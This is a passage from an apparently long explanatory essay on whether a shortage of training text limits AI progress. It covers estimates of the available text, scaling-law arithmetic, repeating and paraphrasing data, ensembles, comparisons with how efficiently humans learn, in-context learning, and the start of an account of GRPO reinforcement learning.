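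If a model needs 10,000 examples to learn a rare skill, and one document in a million contains an example, it has to read 10 billion documents. A skill ten times as rare requires 100 billion. Learning related skills reduces the number of examples the model needs, and careful selection raises the share of documents that contain one, so either can make up for a lack of text. But selection works only if the examples exist, so it doesn't help with tasks that people describe in writing but never record themselves doing.

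*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* notes that the skills developers now want, such as proving new theorems or building a whole codebase, are extremely rare in ordinary text. AI companies therefore pay experts to do these tasks and write down their reasoning, or use models to generate examples. This fits Reed's description of developers fixing one weakness at a time, although each fix can also help with related skills.

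## How far a fixed stock of text can be stretched

A model may need billions of documents to learn a rare skill, and people have written a limited number. Developers can look for more text or get more out of the text they have by training a larger model on it, repeating it or rewriting it. These methods matter for premise 4, that missing data cannot be made quickly, because they need little or no new writing from people.

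### How much text there is

Most research on the subject starts from an estimate by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

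To get the figure of 300 trillion tokens, Villalobos and colleagues began with Google's index, which they estimated at about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each figure raised the middle estimate to 510 trillion. From experiments with filtered web text, they judged that developers can use 10% to 40% of this without making models much worse. They then multiplied the result by up to five, because a model can train on the same text more than once. The 300 trillion therefore already includes repeats, and the number of different usable tokens is roughly 50 to 200 trillion.

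In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can train models better than hand-picked collections of books and papers, and that training on the same text several times does little harm. The estimate of the stock of text rose many times over, although the web had hardly changed.

Companies rarely publish the size of their largest training sets any more, so a check against 2026 has to be indirect. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025. FineWeb, a public collection of cleaned web text without duplicates, has 18.5 trillion, according to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026). The amount of computation also gives a clue. A common rule is to train on 20 tokens for each parameter, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a run of C operations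 needs

D = √(20 · C / 6)

tokens. That is 18 trillion tokens for a run of 10²⁶ operations and 58 trillion for one ten times as large. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than this, because it is cheaper to run afterwards. With five times as many tokens per parameter, the two figures become 41 and 129 trillion. Even the largest is less than half of 300 trillion, so it is unlikely that anyone has used up the whole stock in 2026. The later years of the forecast still look plausible.

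More text exists outside the public web, but it is harder to use. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each have about a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion). Using this text would seriously breach people's privacy, much of it is poorly written, and competing companies own different parts of it. Even if one developer got all of it, the shortage would be delayed by only about a year and a half. Developers could also pay people to write new text. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

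### What a larger model can save

A developer who can't get more text can still buy more chips and train a larger model. DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, with the irreducible loss now written as E, gives an idea of how far this goes:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the three terms as the loss that no model could eliminate, the loss due to the model's limited size, and the loss due to limited data. For Chinchilla, the model term A/N^α is about 0.08 and the data term B/D^β is about 0.16.

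Suppose a developer has a fixed budget. Since computation is proportional to N times D, making the model 1% larger means cutting the data by about 1%. The model term then falls by about α per cent and the data term rises by about β per cent. The budget is best spent when the two changes cancel out:

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

At that point the model term is β/α times as large as the data term. Now let computation be free, so that the developer can make the model as large as they like. The model term disappears. The data term can therefore grow to 1 + β/α times its old size before the loss is back where it started. Because the data term depends on D^β, the developer can cut the data by a factor of

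(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the 2022 constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5, so an infinitely large model could match the balanced one with just under an eighth of the text.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the same formula to new training runs and got quite different exponents, α = 0.283 and β = 0.435, but the factor is again about 8.5. The agreement is partly luck, because moving α across its 95% interval while keeping β fixed gives factors from 6 to 12. The factor also depends on the model the developer starts with. Under the 2022 constants, Chinchilla was already somewhat too large for its data, and its factor is only about 4.4.

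Villalobos and colleagues did a similar calculation for a stock fixed at 300 trillion tokens. They found that enlarging the model could bring the same gains as up to 100 times as much computation in a balanced run. Reaching the full gain would take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. They thought this approach could sustain progress for three to six years, at a slowing pace.

These estimates are probably too high. The formula adds the model term and the data term separately, so a shortage of text raises the loss of a large model by exactly as much as that of a small one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, using models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 100 to 400 million tokens. They found that having less text raised the loss of larger models by more. If that holds at larger scales, an enormous model gains less from a small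 stock of text than the formula predicts, and the true factor is below 8.5.

### Why the weather exponents are no help

The β values of 0.28 and 0.435 are not comparable with the 0.34 to 0.51 that Yu and colleagues found for weather models, even though the numbers are similar. The weather loss is a squared error, while the text loss is the logarithm of a probability. Yu's team also counted repeats in D, whereas the text formula counts only fresh tokens.

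The floor makes an even larger difference. The weather formula has no constant term, so its β describes the whole loss, while β in the text formula describes only the part above the floor, E. With the 2022 constants, a model of unlimited size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of about 1.85. Ten times as much text lowers this to about 1.78. Fitting those two points without a floor would give an exponent of about 0.02 instead of 0.28.

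Even exponents for text are hard to compare, because they can depend on how many runs are left out of the fit. Qin's team left out the 15 worst-fitting of its 356 runs. With all the runs included, β would have been about 0.30, and with 30 left out it would have been 0.48.

### Repeating and rewriting the text

The simplest way to get more training out of a fixed stock of text is to repeat it. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, but that the gains then faded quickly. Their formula gave repeated text the same value for every model. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis found that this value depends a lot on how large the model is and how much text it has.

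They call a token "derived" if it comes from text the developer already has, either as a repeat or as a paraphrase. Each derived token counts as a fraction η of a fresh one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η·D′)^β

Here D is fresh tokens and D′ is derived tokens. If η is 1, a repeat is as good as new text, and if it is 0, the repeat is useless. η falls as derived tokens pile up. With r = D′/D, which for repetition is the number of extra passes, their fit is

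η = (R*/r) · (1 − e^(−r/R*))

However many times the model goes through the text, the extra passes help no more than fresh text R* times the size of the original collection would. Training on the collection repeatedly can therefore at best match training on 1 + R* times as much fresh text.

Qin and colleagues trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens and 120 billion derived ones, which took more than 250,000 hours of chip time. For repetition they found

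R* ≈ 56,000 · (D/N)^(−0.42) · N^(−0.41)

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 600 million parameters has an R* of about 4. Three extra passes are then worth about 2.1 passes of fresh text, so η is 0.7. Repetition reduces the value of the tokens by about a quarter, but by this fit that adds only about 0.04 to a loss of 2.4. This fits reasonably well with the older finding that four passes over the same text are almost as good as fresh text.

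For a model with 7 billion parameters, R* is about 1.5. Three extra passes over the text are worth only about 1.3 passes over the same amount of new text, and no amount of repetition can make the stock worth more than 2.5 times its original size. These figures are extrapolations, since the model is more than ten times as large as any the team trained.

The team used a small language model to paraphrase each document up to 16 times, in formats such as tables and lists of frequently asked questions. The table gives the ceilings from both fits at 20 tokens per parameter.

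| Parameters | R* for repetition | R* for paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 11 | 18 |
| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

These figures seem too pessimistic in implying that paraphrasing is useful for very small models but almost worthless for large ones. The model that did the rewriting had only 1.7 billion parameters, so its paraphrases may have been of little use to a model four times its size. A more capable model might add explanations that the original text left out. Qin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a mixture with about 30% rephrased text made training five to ten times faster, but saving computation is not the same as saving text.

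The fit also deserves some caution. As a test, the team fitted the formula to their two smallest model sizes and used it to predict the losses of models up to 20 times the size. The typical error was about 8%, or 0.24 for a loss of 3, which is larger than many of the gains people hope to get from repetition. The finding that a larger model gains less from each repeat is easier to believe than the exact numbers.

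### When repetition does harm

In Qin's formula, extra passes eventually stop helping, but they never hurt. Lovelace and colleagues found that they can. Their simplest formula keeps the terms of the 2022 law and adds a penalty:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·(1 + R))^β + P · R · N/U

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of extra passes, and P is a fitted constant. Repeated tokens lower the data term as much as new ones would, but the penalty grows with every pass. It grows faster when the model is large compared with the text, because such a model has more room to memorise particular documents. In the most detailed version of the formula, each extra pass raises the penalty by more than the one before.

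The team used the new formula to choose how to train a model on 500 million different tokens with 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The best plan under the original 2022 law is a model with 700 million parameters and ten passes over the text. Under the 2023 formula it is 950 million parameters and seven passes, and under the new one it is 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The team trained all three models, which had perplexities of 20.4, 19.3 and 17.7. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 17.7 means that the model's average uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among 18 equally likely tokens. The new formula also gave the best result in two other tests with smaller budgets, though the margin was very small in one of them.

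The harm from repeating data depends heavily on weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up, so a detail from a single document tends to fade. Raising weight decay to ten times its usual value cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. Differences in weight decay probably explain much of the difference between the two teams' results. Qin's group searched for good values, up to 16 times the usual one, while Lovelace's group fitted its formula separately to runs at fixed values.

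Strong weight decay improves results for text, although stronger regularisation did not for weather. Even with it, more passes over the same text eventually stop helping. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained models on 10 to 100 million tokens. The loss on new text was lowest after about 9 to 14 passes and then rose, even though the loss on the training text kept falling. Larger models reached their best point earlier.

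### Unlimited computing and fixed text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked what a developer should do with a small collection of text and unlimited computing power. They compared several methods on 200 million tokens of web text.

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, with the best model size and number of passes | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, model size going to infinity | 3.43 |
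| Average of many models with 300 million parameters, number going to infinity | 3.27 |
| Both the size and the number of models going to infinity | 3.17 |

With the usual settings, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. The team had to raise weight decay to about 30 times its normal value before larger models were reliably better. The third method, an ensemble, trains several models separately and averages their predictions. Even three models of 300 million parameters did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

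Yang and colleagues' theory helps explain why averaging works and why it stops working. In a simplified setting, the error of K averaged models is

error = S + V/K

V is the part of the error that differs between models because each started from different random numbers. S is the part they all share, including mistakes that come from training on the same text. If S is 0.3 and V is 0.2, one model has an error of 0.5 and the average of four has an error of 0.35, but no number of models can bring it below 0.3. In the team's language experiments, four averaged models beat one model of twice the width by 0.16 with the same amount of computation.

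Kim estimates that the best method needs 5.17 times less text than the usual one. That figure is for the limit of infinitely many infinitely large models, which nobody can train. The best ensemble the team trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, needed 3.75 times less text. An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, but the team avoided most of this by having eight models write text and training one small model on a mixture of that text and the original. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's gain.

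The newest records come from a public competition, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). All entrants get the same 100 million tokens from FineWeb, with almost no limit on computing in the main category, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. The first entry, in February 2026, had a loss of 3.402. By 23 April the record was 3.001, set by an ensemble that took 68 hours on 32 chips.

In June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reached 2.987. The method trains a model in short cycles of two passes over the text. Each cycle starts with large changes to the parameters, which move them to new values. The changes then shrink until the model settles, and the computer saves a copy. Each later copy also learns to match the probabilities that the previous copy gave, including those for wrong answers. It can learn from these, for instance, that "cup" was a better guess than "cloud" when the right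 word was "mug". Finally, the team averages the copies' predictions, using weights fitted on text that none of the copies trained on.

Mandal and colleagues calculate that a simple baseline would need about 12.9 times as much text to match this result. The last improvements took a lot of computation, since the factor was already about 12 after 256 passes in total and it took 960 passes to raise it to 12.9. The factor can't be compared with Kim's 5.17, because Kim's baseline already benefited from repeated text. The models are still very weak by current standards, and the best ensemble got 49% on a test of easy school science questions.

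Researchers keep finding smaller improvements too. Xu and colleagues hid random tokens in the input during part of the training, so that the model couldn't rely on memorised phrases. They estimate that adding this to strong weight decay helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports further gains from changing the batch size and from packing the documents into new sequences before each pass. It also describes a time limit that more chips don't remove, because each update to a model has to wait for the one before. Making the best possible use of a small collection can take so many updates that the developer runs out of time.

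### How much time this buys

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year and the text on the web by about 3%. A developer who keeps model size and data in balance needs twice as much text when computation quadruples, so demand roughly doubles every year. Cutting the text needed by a factor of 5 then delays the shortage by a little over two years, and cutting it by a factor of 12.9 delays it by less than four. The factors in this section overlap, so multiplying them together would be wrong. Epoch's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes a gain from repetition.

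It is unclear whether the savings last at larger scales. Kim's team repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens. The loss fell with more text at nearly the same rate for every method, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. This suggests that the better methods reduce the text needed by a constant factor, however much text there is. But a training set of 18 trillion tokens is more than 10,000 times larger than their largest.

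Cost is a more serious obstacle for the largest models. The *q0* models have 18 parameters for every token of text. At that ratio, a model trained on 18 trillion tokens would have more than 300 trillion parameters, and it would have to go through the text hundreds of times. No developer can afford that, so developers of the largest general models still run out of computing power before they reach the limits of these methods. For now, the methods are useful mainly when text is scarce and the budget is ample.

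This is often the case in specialised fields, and Lovelace and colleagues name mathematics, programming and languages with little written text. None of the methods can supply a skill that the text doesn't show at all, but when a small collection does show it, they can greatly reduce the amount of text needed. Kim's team trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight such models, averaged together, scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens. The team counts this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. However, the model trained on the full collection used older settings. Better settings alone had raised the score of a single model trained on the small collection from 30.6% to 35.8%, so a model trained on the full collection with similarly improved settings would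 probably have scored higher than the eight models.

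## Why people seem to learn from far less data than models

The best methods for stretching a small stock of text cut the amount needed by a factor of about 5 to 13. People seem to do thousands of times better than that. In June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel estimated that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to around 200 million words by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so the ratio lies somewhere between

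10 trillion / 200 million = 50,000

200 trillion / 200 million = 1,000,000

Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 180,000 times the number of words a person learns from. This counts each word as one token. A word is slightly more than that, but the difference hardly matters at this scale.

People show that broad ability does not require trillions of words. If developers could find out what people do differently and copy it, a shortage of text would matter much less.

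Patel's other main example is the teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours. He says Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier life count as training. That looks too high for Waymo's real miles. At 30 miles an hour, its 271 million driverless miles take about 9 million hours, which is 450,000 times as long as the driving practice but only about 100 times as long as the teenager has been awake. Including Waymo's simulated miles would bring the ratio back into Patel's range.

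Comparing word counts is also flawed because people and models end up knowing different things. A leading model can answer questions about tax law, organic chemistry and Icelandic grammar, and no person has that breadth, as Gwern points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. Some of the model's extra text goes toward learning the extra subjects. A fairer test is to train a model on only as many words as a child encounters and see what it learns.

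### Models trained on a child's amount of text

BabyLM, a research competition that started in 2023, does this every year. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. At Patel's rate, a child reaches 100 million words at about age nine. The standard collection mixes conversations with children, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles, and the 2026 round adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. In 2025 the organisers also limited entrants to ten passes over the text, because they thought it implausible that a child relives the same input hundreds of times (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

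The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports a best score of 81% with 10 million words of training and 86% with 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and their pooled answers score 96%. Some of the 2025 entries did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which was trained on trillions of tokens. Most of the extra training data therefore improves a model's basic grammar very little.

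Small language models do worse on harder grammar. To turn "the dog that can swim is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves "is" to the front. A learner who used the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb would say "can the dog that swim is hungry?" Children learn the right rule, and they have adult-like grammar by about age five, after roughly 50 million words. Small language models barely beat chance on such questions, and Bazin and colleagues found no improvement between 10 and 50 million words of training data.

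Models of this size also contain very little knowledge of the world. The scores below come from *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026), whose models are competitive with the 2025 winners.

| What the test checks | Chance | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50% | 72% | 81% |
| Everyday knowledge of the world | 50% | 52% | 55% |
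| Whether a thing has the properties of its category | 50% | 53% | 60% |
| What is in each box after objects move | 20% | 25% | 33% |

Even when children and models get the same number of words, a gap remains between them, and it is much wider for knowledge of the world than for grammar. A nine-year-old, for example, can say what is in a box after somebody has moved a toy out of it. The grammar scores are lower than Bazin's partly because the record-holding model went through its text more than ten times.

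Training models on the kind of language children encounter hasn't closed the gap in data efficiency between models and people. Models trained on conversations with children scored the same on BLiMP, a grammar test, as models trained on Wikipedia text of the same length (4.3 million words), although another comparison favoured the child-oriented text. Putting easy material first, as parents and schools do, doesn't consistently help either. In the 100-million-word category of the BabyLM competition, no 2025 entry beat the previous year's winning design on language tasks.

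### Evolution and what people already know

Patel argues that the genome is too small to support the common explanation that evolution did people's pretraining. The genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, and only 1 to 2% of it codes for proteins. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Recording even one bit for each would take 12,500 gigabytes, so the genome cannot list how strong each connection should be. Patel thinks it more likely that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, and that the learning itself happens within a lifetime.

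This rules out a genome full of facts, but a short instruction can still save a lot of data. The rule that a weather model should treat every patch of the map alike takes up almost no space, and without it the model would have to learn about storms separately in each place. Genes can even supply finished skills, since some prey animals walk within hours of birth. (Human babies need more than 5,000 hours before they can crawl.)

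Some direct evidence suggests that compact structure helps language models too. In 2026 Lee and colleagues trained a model on 160 million tokens of moving grid patterns, generated by simple random rules, before training it on any language. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. This gain is useful but far smaller than a factor of 50,000.

Knowledge from earlier in life probably explains more of why people seem to learn quickly. Dubey and colleagues (2018) had people play a simple platform game in which a character climbs ladders and avoids hazards. Players normally finished in under two minutes. When the researchers redrew the game so that ladders, keys and enemies were no longer recognisable, players took more than 20 minutes to finish. They explored almost at random, and many resorted to memorising moves. Most of these changes hardly affected a reinforcement-learning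 program, tested on a smaller related game, because it had started with no knowledge of what ladders are for.

Pretrained language models also start with a great deal of knowledge, but Patel argues that they still need far more practice than an educated person does. By his account, teaching a model each new skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers and marking schemes, whereas someone who can already program doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. He points to job adverts from the data companies Mercor and Surge for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings. In reinforcement learning, the model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would do a textbook problem once or twice.

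This is the most important objection because it concerns how much data each additional skill requires, which is the subject of premise 1 of the bottleneck argument. But the evidence for it is thin. Job adverts show what companies buy, which may be more than a model needs. A company with millions of customers also wants its model to handle nearly every kind of document, while a trainee only has to handle those in one office. Patel cites no experiment in which a pretrained model and an educated adult learn the same new job to the same standard.

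### Data from the senses

Children also see, hear and touch things, which a count of words leaves out. Patel puts a person's sensory data at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If the figure is 100 billion, Qwen3's data advantage shrinks from 180,000 times to 360 times. Other ways of counting give the child more data than the model. The eyes send the brain roughly 12 million bits of distinct information a second, which adds up to about 300 terabytes over the waking life of a 12-year-old, compared with about 80 terabytes for 40 trillion tokens of text.

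These totals are a poor measure of how much there is to learn from, because most of what reaches the eye is nearly the same as what reached it a moment earlier, just as each hourly weather map is nearly the same as the last. Gwern gives the example of a person sitting in a room and staring at a computer screen.

Blind people provide a better test. Steven Byrnes, who researches what the brain's algorithms imply for AI, estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of sensory data. People blind from birth get none of this data, yet they are just as intelligent as everyone else, except at tasks that need sight. Patel makes a similar point about deaf people who sign and read, who he believes take in far fewer than 200 million words. However, he doesn't estimate how many they do take in, and children who grow up among fluent signers may get plenty of language.

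So the sheer volume of sensory data can't be what makes people intelligent. A smaller amount might still be essential, since even a blind child handles objects, hears them fall and finds out what happens when she pushes them. Small language models score poorly on everyday knowledge, which fits this idea. But adding pictures has so far done little for such models. The 2025 BabyLM baselines that trained on text and captioned images scored about the same on language tasks as a text-only model. Half of the words they trained on came from the captions, so this is a weak test of what seeing does for a child.

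### Choosing what to learn and rehearsing it

A child can choose some of what they learn from by asking a question, picking up an interesting toy or trying again after a mistake, while a model in pretraining takes whatever text comes next. In theory, choosing examples can greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs. Suppose a learner has to find one number between 1 and 1,000, and each example shows whether some number is too high or too low. Ten examples are enough if the learner chooses its guesses well, but random guesses require far more.

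Gwern doubts that children choose anywhere near this well. They watch the same video hundreds of times, and when they explore a computer game they seem to press buttons largely at random. An adult would learn the game much faster. Clever choice is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though a child who chooses badly may still get more useful feedback than a model that doesn't choose at all.

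People can also practise in their heads. Some AI systems do the equivalent by learning a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an action, and then training on attempts simulated by that network. EfficientZero V2 (2024) beat a human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings, about a hundredth as much data as earlier methods used, without playing the game during training. Both results show that extra computation can replace real experience, at least in closed worlds such as games. But EfficientZero V2 scored only about 100 points in a detective game that requires long exploration, where people score about 70,000.

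Byrnes objects that imagined practice can't explain how people learn from so little data, because it takes time. Someone who replays a conversation in her head is mostly not attending to anything new, so rehearsal replaces fresh data instead of adding to it. The arithmetic supports him for chess, since playing AlphaZero's 44 million games mentally at one minute each would take 84 years without sleep. People may rehearse unconsciously and much faster, but Byrnes finds this implausible, and it would be hard to measure.

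### Larger brains

If a synapse is very loosely equivalent to a parameter, the brain is about 20 times the size of a leading model, which Patel puts at around 5 trillion parameters. Larger models learn more from each token, but under DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, even an infinitely large model could cut the data needed by a factor of only about 8.5. That would reduce the 50,000-fold data gap between models and people to nearly 6,000-fold.

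When models are trained on about as many words as a child encounters, larger ones can even do worse. Gülbahar and colleagues trained models with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters. With 10 million words of training text, the best standard model had only 29 million parameters. Larger ones fit the training text more closely but scored lower on the tests. With 100 million words, the largest model had the best average score. The team also built models that run each word through the same layer 16 or 24 times, which adds computation without adding many parameters. With both amounts of text, these did slightly better than standard models, by less than one point on average.

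That study doesn't show whether a brain-sized network would work, because the team could not tune the settings separately for each size. In Kim's experiments, making models larger reliably improved results only when weight decay was far stronger than usual.

Gwern thinks the 2022 law is the wrong guide. It describes models whose developers wanted the lowest loss for a given amount of computation, so it can't be used to predict how well a method designed to save data would work. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training a network of 10 to 100 trillion parameters or more on something like BabyLM's 100 million words, heavily filtered for variety.

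The idea builds on an effect called grokking. In the original experiments, a small network memorised the answers to its training examples in a kind of arithmetic and failed on all others. Researchers kept training it, and much later it began to get new examples right. Weight decay had kept pushing its parameters down until memorising no longer worked well, and the network moved to a general method. Gwern suggests that ordinary language models stop at the memorising stage for many skills, because memorising lowers the loss quickly. On this theory, repeatedly raising and lowering the size of each adjustment during training would move them past that stage. The network would appear to be failing for most of this time. It would also forget most of what it read, as people do, which Gwern counts in the theory's favour.

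Nobody has trained a language model of that size in this way, and the essay is explicitly speculative. It proposes tests that need little compute, such as whether the method makes small models improve faster on very hard arithmetic. The nearest existing result is *q0*, which also trains oversized networks in repeated cycles. Its 12.9-fold saving is more than the 2022 law would predict, but a brain-like learner would need to save thousands of times more. Critics argue that grokking mostly happens in artificial settings, and that a network with well-chosen regularisation can learn the general method smoothly from the start.

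### Whether a missing algorithm explains the rest

Some people conclude that these explanations together account for most of the gap. They think the shocking ratios come from comparing experienced people with untrained networks, or a large brain with a small model. In their view, familiar methods such as world models, larger networks and more rehearsal could close the remaining gap, with more computation as the main tradeoff. They also point out that developers have had little reason to economise on text because it has been easy to get.

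Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with Waymo's data without counting the teenager's earlier life. But he proposes a fair comparison, in which a general learning program spends the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds, then gets 30 hours in a real car. No existing program would become a competent driver this way. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it, since that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

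One reply is that the resulting network would not fit on a car's computer. Tesla's current on-board computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, or roughly one for every 3,000 synapses in the driver's brain. Byrnes doesn't accept that size or cost is the obstacle. His argument seems strong for driving, where companies have spent many years and had strong reasons to try, but it is weaker for language, where buying more text was usually cheaper.

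Byrnes expects someone will eventually find a much better algorithm, perhaps one that could train a human-level system on a single gaming graphics card. Others see the same gap as a sign that human-level AI is far off, because nobody knows how to close it. Both sides can be right that an algorithm is missing and still disagree about when a person or an AI system will find it.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

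Models have a second way of learning that looks much more like a person's. If a user puts a few examples of an unfamiliar notation in the prompt, a good model will often use the notation correctly straight away. Researchers call this in-context learning. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged, unlike fine-tuning, which adjusts them through further training on a small dataset.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same made-up facts either through fine-tuning or in its prompt. One dataset described fictional celebrities, stating, for example, that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. After fine-tuning, the model almost never correctly answered the reverse question of who had directed the film, but it was nearly always right when the whole dataset was in its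 prompt.

The difference between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller for other material. The team built a set of connected facts about 110 kinds of animals and objects and replaced the key words with nonsense, so that "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". Prompting still worked better for reversals and for conclusions that combined two facts. When the training data gave only the larger group a category belonged to, both methods had trouble working out other facts about that category.

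The team then had a model read the training data in its prompt, write down what followed from it, and add these inferences to the fine-tuning data. With this addition, fine-tuning did as well as prompting, and often better. The original data had contained enough information, but the model had not learned what followed from it through ordinary training. At least part of models' inefficiency therefore comes from how they are trained, and more computation can fix that part without new information from the world.

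The later paper *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ranking on a different kind of task. The researchers taught 18 open models artificial languages whose strings of symbols follow a hidden grammar. Each model saw up to 1,024 examples, and passed if it gave valid strings a higher probability than invalid ones, including some with only small errors. Fine-tuning worked better than in-context learning when the test strings came from the same language as the examples. When they came from a different language, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only if that language was close to the original.

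The results are compatible. Gemini could use what it already knew about directors, films and "if all A are B" to draw conclusions from the facts in its prompt. Prior knowledge is much less useful for meaningless strings, and fine-tuning worked better on those. Ghosh and colleagues also found that learning from the prompt depended on which symbols the language used, while fine-tuning was hardly affected. Their models had at most 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones learned better from prompts, so leading models might do better. Still, the pattern resembles the result of Dubey's game, in which people lost most of their speed once familiar things no longer looked familiar.

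Models also need a huge amount of ordinary training before they can learn quickly. The BabyLM organisers considered replacing fine-tuning in some of their tests with prompts that contain no examples, but decided against it because 100 million words are too few for in-context learning to develop reliably. Charpentier and colleagues cite a finding that the internal mechanism behind in-context learning appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than ten times what a person hears and reads by adulthood. What a model learns from a prompt is also lost when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it or trains the model on it.

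This means that even if a skill needs training data for that skill, as premise 1 claims, the amount needed can be very small. A few examples may be enough if the skill resembles what the model has already learned. The less similar the skill is, the more the model depends on slow training with a lot of data.

### When inefficient training still pays

Patel thinks models can be very valuable even if they never become as efficient as people. A person who had to read every public code repository before writing a decent program would not be worth teaching, since life is too short and the finished programmer could work on only one project at a time. A model can read them all, and then every copy can use what it learned. If teaching a skill costs F, each use costs c to run and customers use it n times, then

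cost per use = F/n + c

Suppose it costs $50,000 to train an accountant, who prepares 10,000 tax returns over a career. The training adds $5 to the cost of each return. If a company spends $50 million, a thousand times as much, training a model to do the same job, and the model prepares a billion returns, the training adds only 5 cents to the cost of each. So even if the model is far worse at learning than the accountant, its training can cost a hundredth as much per return.

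The calculation changes for rare skills. If only 10,000 people ever need a certain kind of return, the same $50 million adds $5,000 to the cost of each one. It also changes when the rules are different every year, because the company has to pay again before it has earned the money back. Patel therefore expects AI companies to do well with common office tasks and to have more trouble with jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day. He counts software engineering among those jobs, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

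## How models make new training data by checked practice

A developer who has no examples of a task done well can sometimes use reinforcement learning with a verifier to make the model produce them. Dwarkesh Patel describes this as turning computing power into synthetic data. The method is directly relevant to premise 4, that missing data cannot be made quickly, because a computer can run a program's tests in seconds and repeat them millions of times.

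### One round of practice

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a widely used procedure in 2024 called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. One round goes like this:

1. The computer gives the model a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer.
2. The model writes a group of attempts, which differ because it picks each token at random from its own probabilities.
3. The verifier scores each attempt, here with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
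4. The computer compares each score with the average of the group.
5. Training adjusts the model so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

The comparison in step 4 is

advantage = (score − group average) / s

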